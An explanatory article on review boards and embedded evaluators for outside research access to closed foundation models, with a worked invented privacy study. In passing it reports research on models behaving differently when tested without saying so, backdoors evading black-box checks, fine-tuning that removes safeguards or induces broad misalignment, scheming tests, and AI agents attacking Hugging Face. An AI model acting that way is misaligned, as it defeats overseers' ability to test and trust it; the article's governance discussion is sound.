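# Review boards for external research access to foundation models: design, membership and the developer's role

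## Research access to closed AI models

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which gave the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Given only written instructions, GPT-3 could do passable work on many tasks its developer had never explicitly trained it for. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

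Many leading developers keep their models closed. They hold the weights on their own servers, sell use of the models, and decide what outsiders may see. External research access is the permission and technical means for people outside the developer to study such a model. In May 2022, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, by Liang, Bommasani and two colleagues at Stanford, proposed that a review board with members from several groups judge researchers' requests for this access, instead of each developer judging them alone.

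The argument for outside study starts from the fact that people adapt one model to so many uses that no single organization can foresee everything that will go wrong. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, give outside researchers the jobs of spotting new risks and checking developers' claims. There is decent evidence that outsiders do spot new risks. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, list flaws that outside researchers found in released systems, including weaknesses that show up in less widely used languages and ways to use the developer's own service to train away a model's safeguards without being detected.

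Claims about closed models are harder to check because the developer has most of the information. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that developers see how people use their models and how the models fail, while outsiders mostly don't. Developers also seem to be publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque areas.

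### Forms of access, from weakest to strongest

In the weakest form of access, the researcher sends a test to the developer, who runs it and returns the results. This suits a study whose design is already finished, such as one testing whether a bias measured in a small open model also appears in a much larger closed one. The developer keeps close oversight and doesn't have to maintain a research service. But its staff become a bottleneck, and the researcher can't follow up an odd answer with another prompt. The researcher also has to trust the developer to report the results accurately.

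API (application programming interface) access lets a researcher's program send prompts directly to a model on the developer's servers and receive its outputs. The developer can monitor this traffic and cut it off. Prompts and outputs are enough for studies that few companies seem likely to commission about themselves, such as a test of whether a company's models describe scandals about that company more mildly than other companies' models do. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) estimated this partiality for individual models. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4.20 was +0.183, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.161 to 0.205. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick it was +0.017, and the interval included zero.

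API access doesn't let researchers examine a model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this black-box access and note that sampling can't efficiently cover the space of possible prompts. They also report that black-box methods have been unreliable at detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behavior. When a closed system declines to answer, outsiders often can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the exchange.

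Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for access that adds some view of a model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, or the ability to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further on the researcher's own data. Fine-tuning let researchers test whether training a model on a narrow harmful task affects its behaviour on other tasks. Betley and colleagues trained several models on programming answers that contained security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then produced toxic and otherwise harmful output on general prompts unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational. The effect was among the strongest in GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune without access to its weights.

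With the weights, a researcher can read and change everything a model computes on the way to an output. This matters for questions where the output may mislead, such as whether a model behaves differently under test without mentioning the test in its text. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied this by probing and altering the internal activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes for each prompt). In most of the open-weight models surveyed, the text almost never mentioned a test, so a monitor that reads only outputs would miss any such effect. Researchers could do this work because the developers had published the weights. Testing whether the findings apply to the strongest closed models would require similar access to those models. A developer can provide it by hosting the weights on its own machines and letting researchers work on them under supervision, without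 allowing downloads.

Training data and code come last in this order, though the order is only approximate here. They let a researcher study how a model was made or build another one, but a person can have the weights without knowing anything about the data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore treats them as a separate kind of access rather than the top of the scale. Access to training data lets researchers examine what a model learned from. Harrington and Vermeulen describe audits of LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train certain foundation models, which found racist material and images of child sexual abuse. Outsiders cannot run that audit on a leading closed model, because developers withhold the data for legal, reputational and competitive reasons. A researcher with the data, the code and enough computing power could also remove part of the data, retrain the model, and see what changed.

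Outsiders rarely get the higher levels of access on this scale. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they often have only black-box API access, and even that is at the developer's discretion.

### Wider study and wider misuse

Developers have reason to limit access because most of what helps a researcher also helps an attacker. Liang and colleagues write that open release produces knowledge about a model, including its dangers, but also lets someone deploy the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues give more specific examples. Evaluators who want to know the most dangerous thing a model can do may need a version without its trained refusals, which a malicious evaluator could use to plan a cyberattack. Next-word probabilities make capability estimates more accurate, but they also allow outsiders to work out parts of a model's proprietary design.

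A safety researcher trying to break a model's safeguards sends much the same prompts as a criminal would, and Harrington and Vermeulen note that the two look identical to the developer. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know who is sending the prompts and for what purpose.

How much caution this justifies depends heavily on the form of access. A developer can end API access immediately, but it can't recall published weights. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave the model offensive-hacking and risky biology tasks, and it refused none of them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 was about level with the best closed models from four months earlier.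 CAISI, its American counterpart, judged the model significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models. The two findings are consistent because models are improving fast enough for four months to make a large difference. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

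These results support arguments both for and against giving researchers access to closed models. If anyone will be able to download a similar capability within months, refusing an identified academic who wants monitored API access prevents little harm. But a new capability may be most dangerous during those months, because defenders have not yet caught up. The argument for refusal is strongest for deep access to the newest models and much weaker for ordinary prompting of models already on sale.

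Charnock and colleagues suggest making deep access safer through accounts that expire, logs of everything an evaluator does, nondisclosure agreements and work on the developer's premises. They think such measures can likely contain the risks, though their confidence rests mostly on practice in other industries. If they are even roughly right, a developer usually has to decide which form of access to give, to whom and on what conditions, rather than simply whether to open or close a model.

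### Three circles of recipients

Liang and colleagues sort the people who could receive access to a model into three circles. The inner circle is colleagues the developer already knows and trusts, the middle circle is people who respond to a public call and are approved, and the outer circle is the general public. Each wider circle brings more diverse viewpoints but less trust. They propose widening access in stages, with conditions at each stage. Before a model is released to the public, for example, there should have been time to analyze it, and it should have met a safety standard.

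The inner circle gets access largely through existing relationships. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes a case close to this pattern, in which a developer let the British institute, a government team it works with, test an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release. Opening a model to the public requires a decision about the model but not about any particular person.

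Applicants in the middle circle are strangers with a specific plan, and somebody has to decide whether to admit each of them. Fixed eligibility rules, such as admitting anyone with a university post, are common but can't settle these decisions alone. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten academic access programs in September 2026 and found stated eligibility conditions in nine. A rule about affiliation screens people, but much of the risk lies in the project. A linguist who wants to prompt a public model and a security researcher who wants to strip the safeguards from an unreleased one may both hold university posts. Free credits and staff time are also limited, so eligible applicants will end up competing with one another. Whoever chooses between them has to weigh what a study could teach against the harm it could enable, and gains power over what the world learns about the model.

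### When the developer chooses its own critics

If the developer decides who gets access, it is choosing who may look for faults in its own product. Longpre and colleagues, arguing for safe harbors (promises not to sue or suspend researchers who study a system in good faith), reported a "strong impression" among applicants that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programs. Researchers without connections might never hear back, or might be rejected without a reason. The paper also describes an artist who found that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted work. The company then repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or justification.

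Longpre and colleagues' account is good evidence that researchers have these grievances, but poor evidence of how often they are justified. They say their themes come from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, which they call an "imperfect sample". The sample leaves out people who chose not to do safety research, lacked access, or stayed away for fear of legal trouble. The account also gives no counts of applications, approvals or unanswered requests.

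Later publications add less than they might appear to. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, repeat that companies generally pick the participants in their own programs and that this makes favoritism more likely, but all six of them also worked on the 2024 paper. Two of the six, Liang and Bommasani, had proposed the review board in 2022. Harrington and Vermeulen did their own interviews and conclude that developers can favor research that threatens them less commercially, yet on favoritism at OpenAI they cite Longpre and colleagues. They do add one admission from a developer. OpenAI acknowledged that the outside testers it recruited for GPT-4 before release leaned toward English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain. (It has since recruited more widely.)

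Longpre and colleagues say that some applications may go unanswered simply because companies have assigned few people to read them and have a backlog. But an applicant who gets no reasons can't tell whether the cause was understaffing or bias. Readers of the published research can't tell either, because they see only the studies that went ahead and don't know which ones the developer turned away. The problem for readers seems more serious, and it would remain even if every developer chose fairly.

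### Legitimacy and norms

Liang and colleagues wrote that a board dominated by developers would be unlikely to gain public trust, and added "rightfully so". The phrase matters because a body can be popular without being legitimate. A body is legitimate when those affected have good reason to accept its decisions, including the ones they dislike. The 2022 proposal appeals to three standards that bear on legitimacy, but does not present them as a definition.

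A process for deciding research access can be judged by who takes part, how fair the procedure is, and how good the results are. Access decisions affect developers, researchers and the people who live with the resulting products, and any group left out has less reason to accept those decisions. A fair procedure treats similar requests alike, gives applicants reasons, and prevents reviewers with a stake in the outcome from deciding it. Results are good if useful studies go ahead and dangerous ones do not, but they are the hardest of the three to check because a rejected study produces no findings.

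A review process can do well on one standard and badly on another. A developer's own safety team may know best which studies would be most useful, and so do well on results, while outsiders have no say. A carefully balanced board with published criteria could take so long that the model is obsolete by the time it approves a study.

In 2022 each developer set its own release policy. Meta and EleutherAI favored broadly open release, OpenAI offered the public only an API, and Google had published only papers about its largest models. Liang and colleagues hoped that the community could develop norms to govern such choices, rather than relying only on each developer to decide well.

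A community norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people follow partly because others do and expect them to. In software security, for example, researchers commonly give a company a set period, usually 90 days, to fix a flaw before publishing it. By contrast, Longpre and colleagues found that people who test AI models differ widely even on whether to notify the company first.

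## How a request would pass through the board proposed in 2022

The board proposed by Liang and colleagues would consider each request individually, looking at who the researcher was, their purpose, the model and form of access they wanted, and the timing. Liang and colleagues thought benefits and risks were much easier to weigh for a specific request than in general. They also wanted shared norms to develop from these decisions and expected this to happen as the decisions accumulated, but they don't explain how.

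*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), had already suggested that universities could help establish norms by setting up ethics review boards. Sastry replied, in CRFM's *In response to “On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models”* (2021), that ideas for governing access were "well worth researching".

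### Why developers should not decide alone

Liang and colleagues used "release" to mean giving outside researchers access to models, data or code, and did not cover product launches. Developers' policies on such access differed widely in May 2022. Meta, EleutherAI and the BigScience project led by Hugging Face favored broadly open release, while OpenAI argued for releasing in stages. Microsoft offered an API to a restricted set of academics. Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models.

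Liang and colleagues didn't expect developers to converge on one policy, but they gave two reasons why each should not set its own independently. First, a single developer could release something powerful and unsafe that would harm everybody. They argued that models were improving too fast for anyone to be sure about the next ones, though they did not claim that the models of 2022 were that dangerous. Second, developers would gain from pooling what they learn, because otherwise each has to rediscover the same harms, hurting itself and society. Companies under pressure to move quickly also tend to spend too little on responsible development, and Liang and colleagues thought collaboration and transparency could help.

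The board is better suited to sharing practice, the second reason, than to restraining a reckless developer, the first. It only advises on requests, and if a developer posts its weights for anyone to download, nobody needs to send the board a request. The board could then influence that developer only indirectly, through norms. Its members would share practice nearly every time they discussed a case.

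### The call and the proposal

The developer first posts a call for proposals, listing the models on offer and the research it considers most critical. Liang and colleagues don't describe a way for researchers to request a model that no call covers, so the developer shapes the research agenda before the board sees any proposals.

Suppose a developer posts a call for privacy research on its newest closed model, and a computer scientist at a university wants to know whether the model has memorized real people's email addresses and phone numbers. She writes a proposal of two to three pages, the recommended length, covering her goals, why they matter and what the field would learn if the study worked. She also has to state the type of access and the computing budget she needs, and include an ethics statement on possible harms and how she would reduce them. If she has sent the same proposal to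 another developer, she links to it so that the reviewers can coordinate.

Preliminary results on smaller models would strengthen the request, and in this case they would also show why ordinary API access isn't enough. A model can produce a correct email address without having memorized it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in 32 languages in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* They used models with public training data, so they could tell which addresses the models had seen. They gave each model the 100 tokens (word pieces) just before an address in the training text. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed the address correctly about 1% of the time.

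But the models succeeded mostly when the prompt already contained much of the email address. Luo and colleagues measured this overlap as the length of the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the address, divided by the length of the address. For the largest model, the overlap averaged 0.90 when the model got the address right and 0.50 when it did not. For prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. Given someone's name and employer, a model can often guess the address, much as a person could.

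To tell whether the model remembers an address or is guessing, the researcher in the invented case wants the probability that the model assigns to each part of the address. This shows how readily the model would produce the address, even if it happens to answer with something else. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen reported that OpenAI gave researchers these probabilities for the five most likely next tokens. But according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), OpenAI does not provide them for GPT-5, and Anthropic's API does not return them at all.

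She also needs to know whether an address was in the training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked every output of three models against the full text used to train them. They could do this only because the developers had published all of that text. Most developers, even of open-weight models, don't. Their design is worth copying because it covers both attackers and ordinary users. They tried five kinds of prompt, from no prompt at all to the opening of a real training document. The models reproduced much less training text when given everyday sentences than when given document openings. But in three of the four pairings of model and training set, they reproduced about as much with no prompt as with document openings, or more. Most of this was boilerplate such as software licenses.

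The invented proposal asks for token probabilities and a searchable copy of the training data. If the researcher follows Barmina and colleagues and collects 10,000 responses of up to 256 tokens for each of five kinds of prompt, she will budget for at most 12.8 million tokens of model output. In the ethics statement, she promises to publish only totals, delete the addresses afterwards, and tell the developer about any leak before she publishes.

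### Review and negotiation

The board's chairs would assign the proposal to at least three members, one of whom represents the developer. These reviewers would judge its scientific merit, its importance and the robustness of its ethics statement. Liang and colleagues concede that importance is subjective, and say the board might give priority to safety and bias. They also ask researchers for a plan to manage security risks, but security is not a separate criterion, so reviewers would presumably have to consider it under ethics.

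Reviewers could also ask the researcher questions and get answers while the review is still open. This step is borrowed from the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, where it helps prevent misunderstandings. The board would have to manage its reviewers' workload, quality and impartiality, and the proposal was to draw on experience from conferences and from Stanford's ethics review of research proposals. That experience is only partly reliable as a guide, because reviewers who read the same proposal often disagree.

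In the invented case, the panel consists of a privacy engineer from the developer, a language researcher from another university, and a lawyer from a digital rights group. The language researcher asks how the study will tell whether the model memorized an address or guessed it, and the applicant agrees to count only addresses that the prompt doesn't give away. The engineer objects to the searchable copy of the training data because it would let an outsider look up any of the personal details and copyrighted text in it. This is a realistic objection. Harrington and Vermeulen noted that OpenAI, Google and Midjourney all faced legal challenges over how they had obtained their training data.

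The 2022 proposal anticipates some negotiation over the type of access at this point. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) argues that researchers should get the least access that is enough for their project. As a compromise between full access to a dataset and none, it suggests a limited number of queries about whether a particular piece of text is in the dataset. The lawyer proposes this compromise. The applicant may now submit 5,000 pieces of text, and the developer's system will answer yes or no to each.

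The language researcher asks how anybody would notice a false "no". The applicant therefore adds some passages that almost any large collection of web text must contain, such as common software licenses. These would expose a system that always answered "no", but not one that gave false answers only in embarrassing cases. The engineer asks what the search would cost. Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to make one dataset of about six trillion tokens searchable. A developer may already have a searchable index for its own use, but if it doesn't, even a modest-sounding request could be expensive.

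The chairs then summarize the reviews and recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the request. Liang and colleagues mention no vote and no rule for a divided panel, so the recommendation depends largely on the chairs' judgment. They also do not say who would choose the chairs. In this case, two reviewers support the revised request, the engineer opposes it, and the chairs recommend approval.

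### The developer's decision

The developer would make the final decision and could go against the recommendation, but the wider community would be able to see if it did. Liang and colleagues expected discussion to bring up new information and change the developer's mind in some cases.

In this example, the developer refuses the request because its lawyers fear that a tool confirming which texts the company trained on would help people who are suing it over copyright. The board then makes public that it had recommended approval.

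The developer's only penalty for refusing a request would be publicity. The proposal sets no deadline for the decision, describes no appeal, and doesn't require the developer to give reasons. Readers would still learn that somebody had wanted to study memorized personal data in this model and that the developer had refused. Under the programs that developers run themselves, such refusals usually aren't made public.

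Liang and colleagues recommended openness unless there is a compelling reason for confidentiality, but left the board to decide whether to publish the proposals and reviews and whether to name the people involved. If the board published only that a developer had refused a request against its advice, outsiders could not tell whether the developer had a serious legal worry or wanted to avoid bad news. The developer's power to refuse is the most contestable part of the design, though without it, perhaps no developer would have been willing to take part.

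A refusal can end a research project. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers, and seven of them, all seven based mainly at universities, said that lack of access to suitable models could decide whether a project went ahead. The applicant in the invented case can still ask for less, so she resubmits her proposal without the lookups. She would now give the developer a list of the addresses that the model reproduced, and its staff would report only how many of them were in the training data. This no longer confirms that any particular text was there. The panel notes that no outsider can check the total but recommends approval, and the developer agrees.

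The study can now go ahead, but it is weaker in the part where the developer had most to lose. If the staff report that very few of the addresses were in the training data, readers will have to trust them.

### Release

In the last step, the developer provides the agreed access, here an account that returns token probabilities and covers 12.8 million tokens of output. Liang and colleagues regarded release as a continuing responsibility, like maintaining software. The developer should tell users when it changes or withdraws a model, and users should have a public way to report its failures. If the developer updated the model halfway through the invented study without saying so, the two halves of the results would come from different models. Bucknall and Trager go further and recommend keeping old versions available so that others can repeat the work.

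The 2022 proposal does not cover what happens to the results. Its five steps would allow a developer to approve a study only on condition that the developer reads the paper first, or that certain findings are left out. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues that outside scrutiny is independent only if the developer gives up some control in four areas: who does the work and who pays them, which questions and methods they use, what access they get, and what happens to the findings. By that standard, the 2022 board would loosen the developer's control over the choice of researchers. It would have less effect on control over questions and access, because the developer writes the call and makes the final decision, and no effect on control over the findings.

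### Incentives and members

Liang and colleagues recognized that the board would work only if everyone involved had strong incentives to take part. A developer would get release advice from a body that others trust and an organized way to ask outsiders for help, and it would no longer have to set release standards alone. Researchers would get a way to access models, along with feedback on how to study them responsibly. The public would benefit from wider but still careful access, closer cooperation between developers and outside researchers, and more transparency.

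The developer's incentives look weakest, and the process can't start without a developer. A company can already consult outsiders privately and invite researchers to apply to its own program. By joining the board, it would gain some credibility but would also accept a public record of every time it rejected the board's advice. The 2022 proposal lists board members among those who need an incentive but doesn't specify what they would get for their work.

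Under the 2022 proposal, the board should be knowledgeable, representative and legitimate. It should understand both what foundation models can and can't do and the social and ethical effects of technology. Its members should come from academia, industry and civil society, and from a broad range of institutions and demographic groups. To be legitimate, it should not be dominated by developers. But a board with no developers might get less done and "become untethered to reality", so the proposal called for a "pragmatic balance".

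The 2022 proposal does not specify the balance of members on the board. It gives no number of seats, no limit on any group's share of them, and no method of appointment. Expertise and independence from developers can also conflict, because in 2022 many of the people who knew most about the largest models worked for the companies that had built them.

### Later descriptions and the board's fate

Later writers have described the board as more independent than the 2022 proposal made it. In their 2024 case for safe harbors, Longpre and colleagues called it "an independent Foundation Models Review Board" and wrote that review boards would "delegate the responsibility of access selection to independent third parties". In the 2022 text, however, the developer has a reviewer on every panel and makes the final decision. The mismatch is surprising because Liang and Bommasani co-wrote both papers. The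 2024 wording may be a loose summary, or their view of what such a board should be may have changed. In October 2023, Bucknall and Trager had already likened the board to a trusted and independent intermediary between developers and researchers.

The difference matters because Longpre and colleagues were complaining about corporate favoritism, and a reader relying on their summary would think the 2022 board took selection away from the developer. Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever controls how access is granted holds "de-facto veto power" over outside scrutiny, and the developer keeps that control in the board Liang and colleagues designed.

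No such board seems to exist. Six searches in early December 2026 (three of the web, two of research preprints and one of the news) found none. They did not cover later statements by the proposal's four authors, so they could have missed a small or short-lived pilot. The authors thank Jeff Dean of Google and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, for their feedback, so people inside the companies knew of the idea, but giving feedback did not commit the companies to it. The authors said they favored "starting small" and "taking action", but their proposal names no host, budget or participating developer.

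Later publications also suggest that nobody built the board. In August 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen were still recommending to policymakers that an independently mediated access program be created. In November 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) said that outside evaluation typically happens when companies opt in or pay for it, on terms the company's side controls. The closest equivalent in that month's news was OpenAI's own program, under which staff from four outside organizations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the program fell far short of what the company had promised.

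## Who decides on access in 2026

With no review board in place, developers still make nearly all decisions about access. Since 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun letting a few chosen organizations work inside their companies, where they can see material that outside evaluators usually did not see. Some of these organizations have also won the right to tell the public what the company refused them. The 2022 proposal relied on similar publicity to restrain developers.

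Very few people get this deeper access. The two companies have named six organizations, none of them a university. One is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) and works with both companies. A researcher with a good idea but no invitation has no obvious way to get access.

### Models as research tools

Some programs that companies offer academics are not for studying AI. A chemist, for example, might get free use of a model to analyze data or write code for a chemistry paper. OpenAI allotted places in one such program by lottery in August 2026, and in November it admitted academics first come, first served. Google has a program for 200 European scientists.

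Random selection and first come, first served are reasonable ways to allocate these free accounts. If the wrong chemist gets a place, the company loses a little computing time, and nothing the chemist publishes is likely to embarrass it. Nobody has to judge a project, so having friends at the company shouldn't help, though first come, first served favors people who hear about the program early. Someone could use a free account to study the model itself, but would presumably get only the black-box access that any paying customer has, without the token probabilities that the privacy researcher in the earlier example needed.

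### Invited testers at OpenAI

OpenAI has worked with outside testers since it launched GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside labs run their own evaluations of dangerous abilities, reviewers check OpenAI's methods, and subject experts try the model on tasks from their field. OpenAI picks all of these people and calls them qualified and trusted, but it gives no detailed criteria and describes no way to apply.

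By default, OpenAI gives testers models that it intends to release. If OpenAI agrees that a question requires more access, it may give them a version that answers even harmful requests, or the model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before answering).

The contract excerpts that OpenAI attached to the post allow testers to use their findings for noncommercial research, but require them to submit the findings to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing anything. OpenAI treats as confidential the tester's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any model that it hasn't released by the planned publication date. Read literally, these terms would prevent a tester whose paper was blocked from describing the clause that allowed OpenAI to block it. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts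 noncommercial research on publicly available versions.

OpenAI says it reviews papers for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, Apollo Research (a lab that tests whether models scheme against their developers) and Irregular have published reports after such a review. But the excerpts include no limit on OpenAI's grounds for refusing a paper, and people outside OpenAI can't count the papers that were never published.

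OpenAI offers every tester money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results, but testers who hope for another contract still have some reason to soften their criticism.

The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models came fairly close to what Liang and colleagues had in mind. Before releasing the models' weights, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst that a malicious user could do with them. It then published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The reviewers were not an independent board, because OpenAI chose both them and the question they considered.

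### METR inside Anthropic

The idea of "embedding" evaluators inside AI companies quickly gained support in September 2026. Details of an attack by OpenAI-run AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had alarmed the field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", NPR reported. Companies including Anthropic also signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

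METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, on terms that left Anthropic in control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The three reviewers saw only the risk report.

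The newer terms are much more generous. On October 15 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) described their use of internal tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require redactions.

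Anthropic selects the evaluators. Unlike OpenAI in 2025, it has published some selection criteria. It wants evaluators who have expertise in assessing frontier models, including how evaluations can go wrong, and who are independent, meaning they hold no equity in Anthropic and don't depend on it financially. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

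Anthropic embeds outsiders because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of this material would help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive. So a trusted outsider looks at it and tells the public what it means. This only works if the public has grounds to believe the outsider without seeing the material.

The first test was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence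 it could and couldn't discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

Anthropic redacted nothing from the earlier report, even though it had a full veto, but redacted a great deal from the later one, over which it had no veto. This is probably because the earlier reviewers had read one document, while the embedded team had seen far more that a competitor would want. If so, deeper access will tend to produce better-informed conclusions that readers are less able to check. The pattern could easily not hold, since these are only two reports on different subjects.

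The report could still harm Anthropic after the redactions. NPR reported that it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has described its terms in the most useful detail.

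Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff work at OpenAI's offices and review how well OpenAI's internal tests catch problems such as deception. They get privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They also get access to raw chains of thought, some of the internal tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

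OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team before they start work, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can later ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce has said it will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. First, OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce may tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Second, Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction seems more serious, because outsiders have no other way to study a model that a company uses but never releases. Only OpenAI and its overseers would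 learn of a worrying result about such a model.

The Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, receives the complete, unredacted findings. Disputes over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This is better than appealing to the manager who refused the request, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governing structure, and nobody outside that structure can order OpenAI to grant access.

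Apollo Research has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six for four months, with "scoped rules of access" and an agreed right to explain the limits of its work in public. Apollo's summary of its terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), promises two public reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding makes the company look bad. The 2025 contract excerpts contain no such limit.

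Apollo also accepted an unusual rule about conversations. If an engineer tells an assessor that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the gap limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an assessor who misunderstands a casual remark. It also makes employees' remarks harder to publish, though they may be the quickest way to learn about a problem.

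OpenAI lets METR set its own priorities for its first assessment, but only within one large training run and the access agreed for it. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and OpenAI said that Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. That seems fair, and it means that "embedded assessor" covers both people who report to the public and people who mostly help the company.

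### "Employee-like" access and the dispute with Apollo

Critics said these arrangements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's assessors can talk freely with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

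OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides can be right, since sensitive access may also be narrow. But the critics have the better case on whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it had no obvious reason to understate what it was given. Anthropic had already given METR something much closer to what Altman described, so the promise could have been kept. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce says the two have agreed that they intend to do a fuller assessment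 with deeper access in early 2027.

By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026; Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during the talks. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

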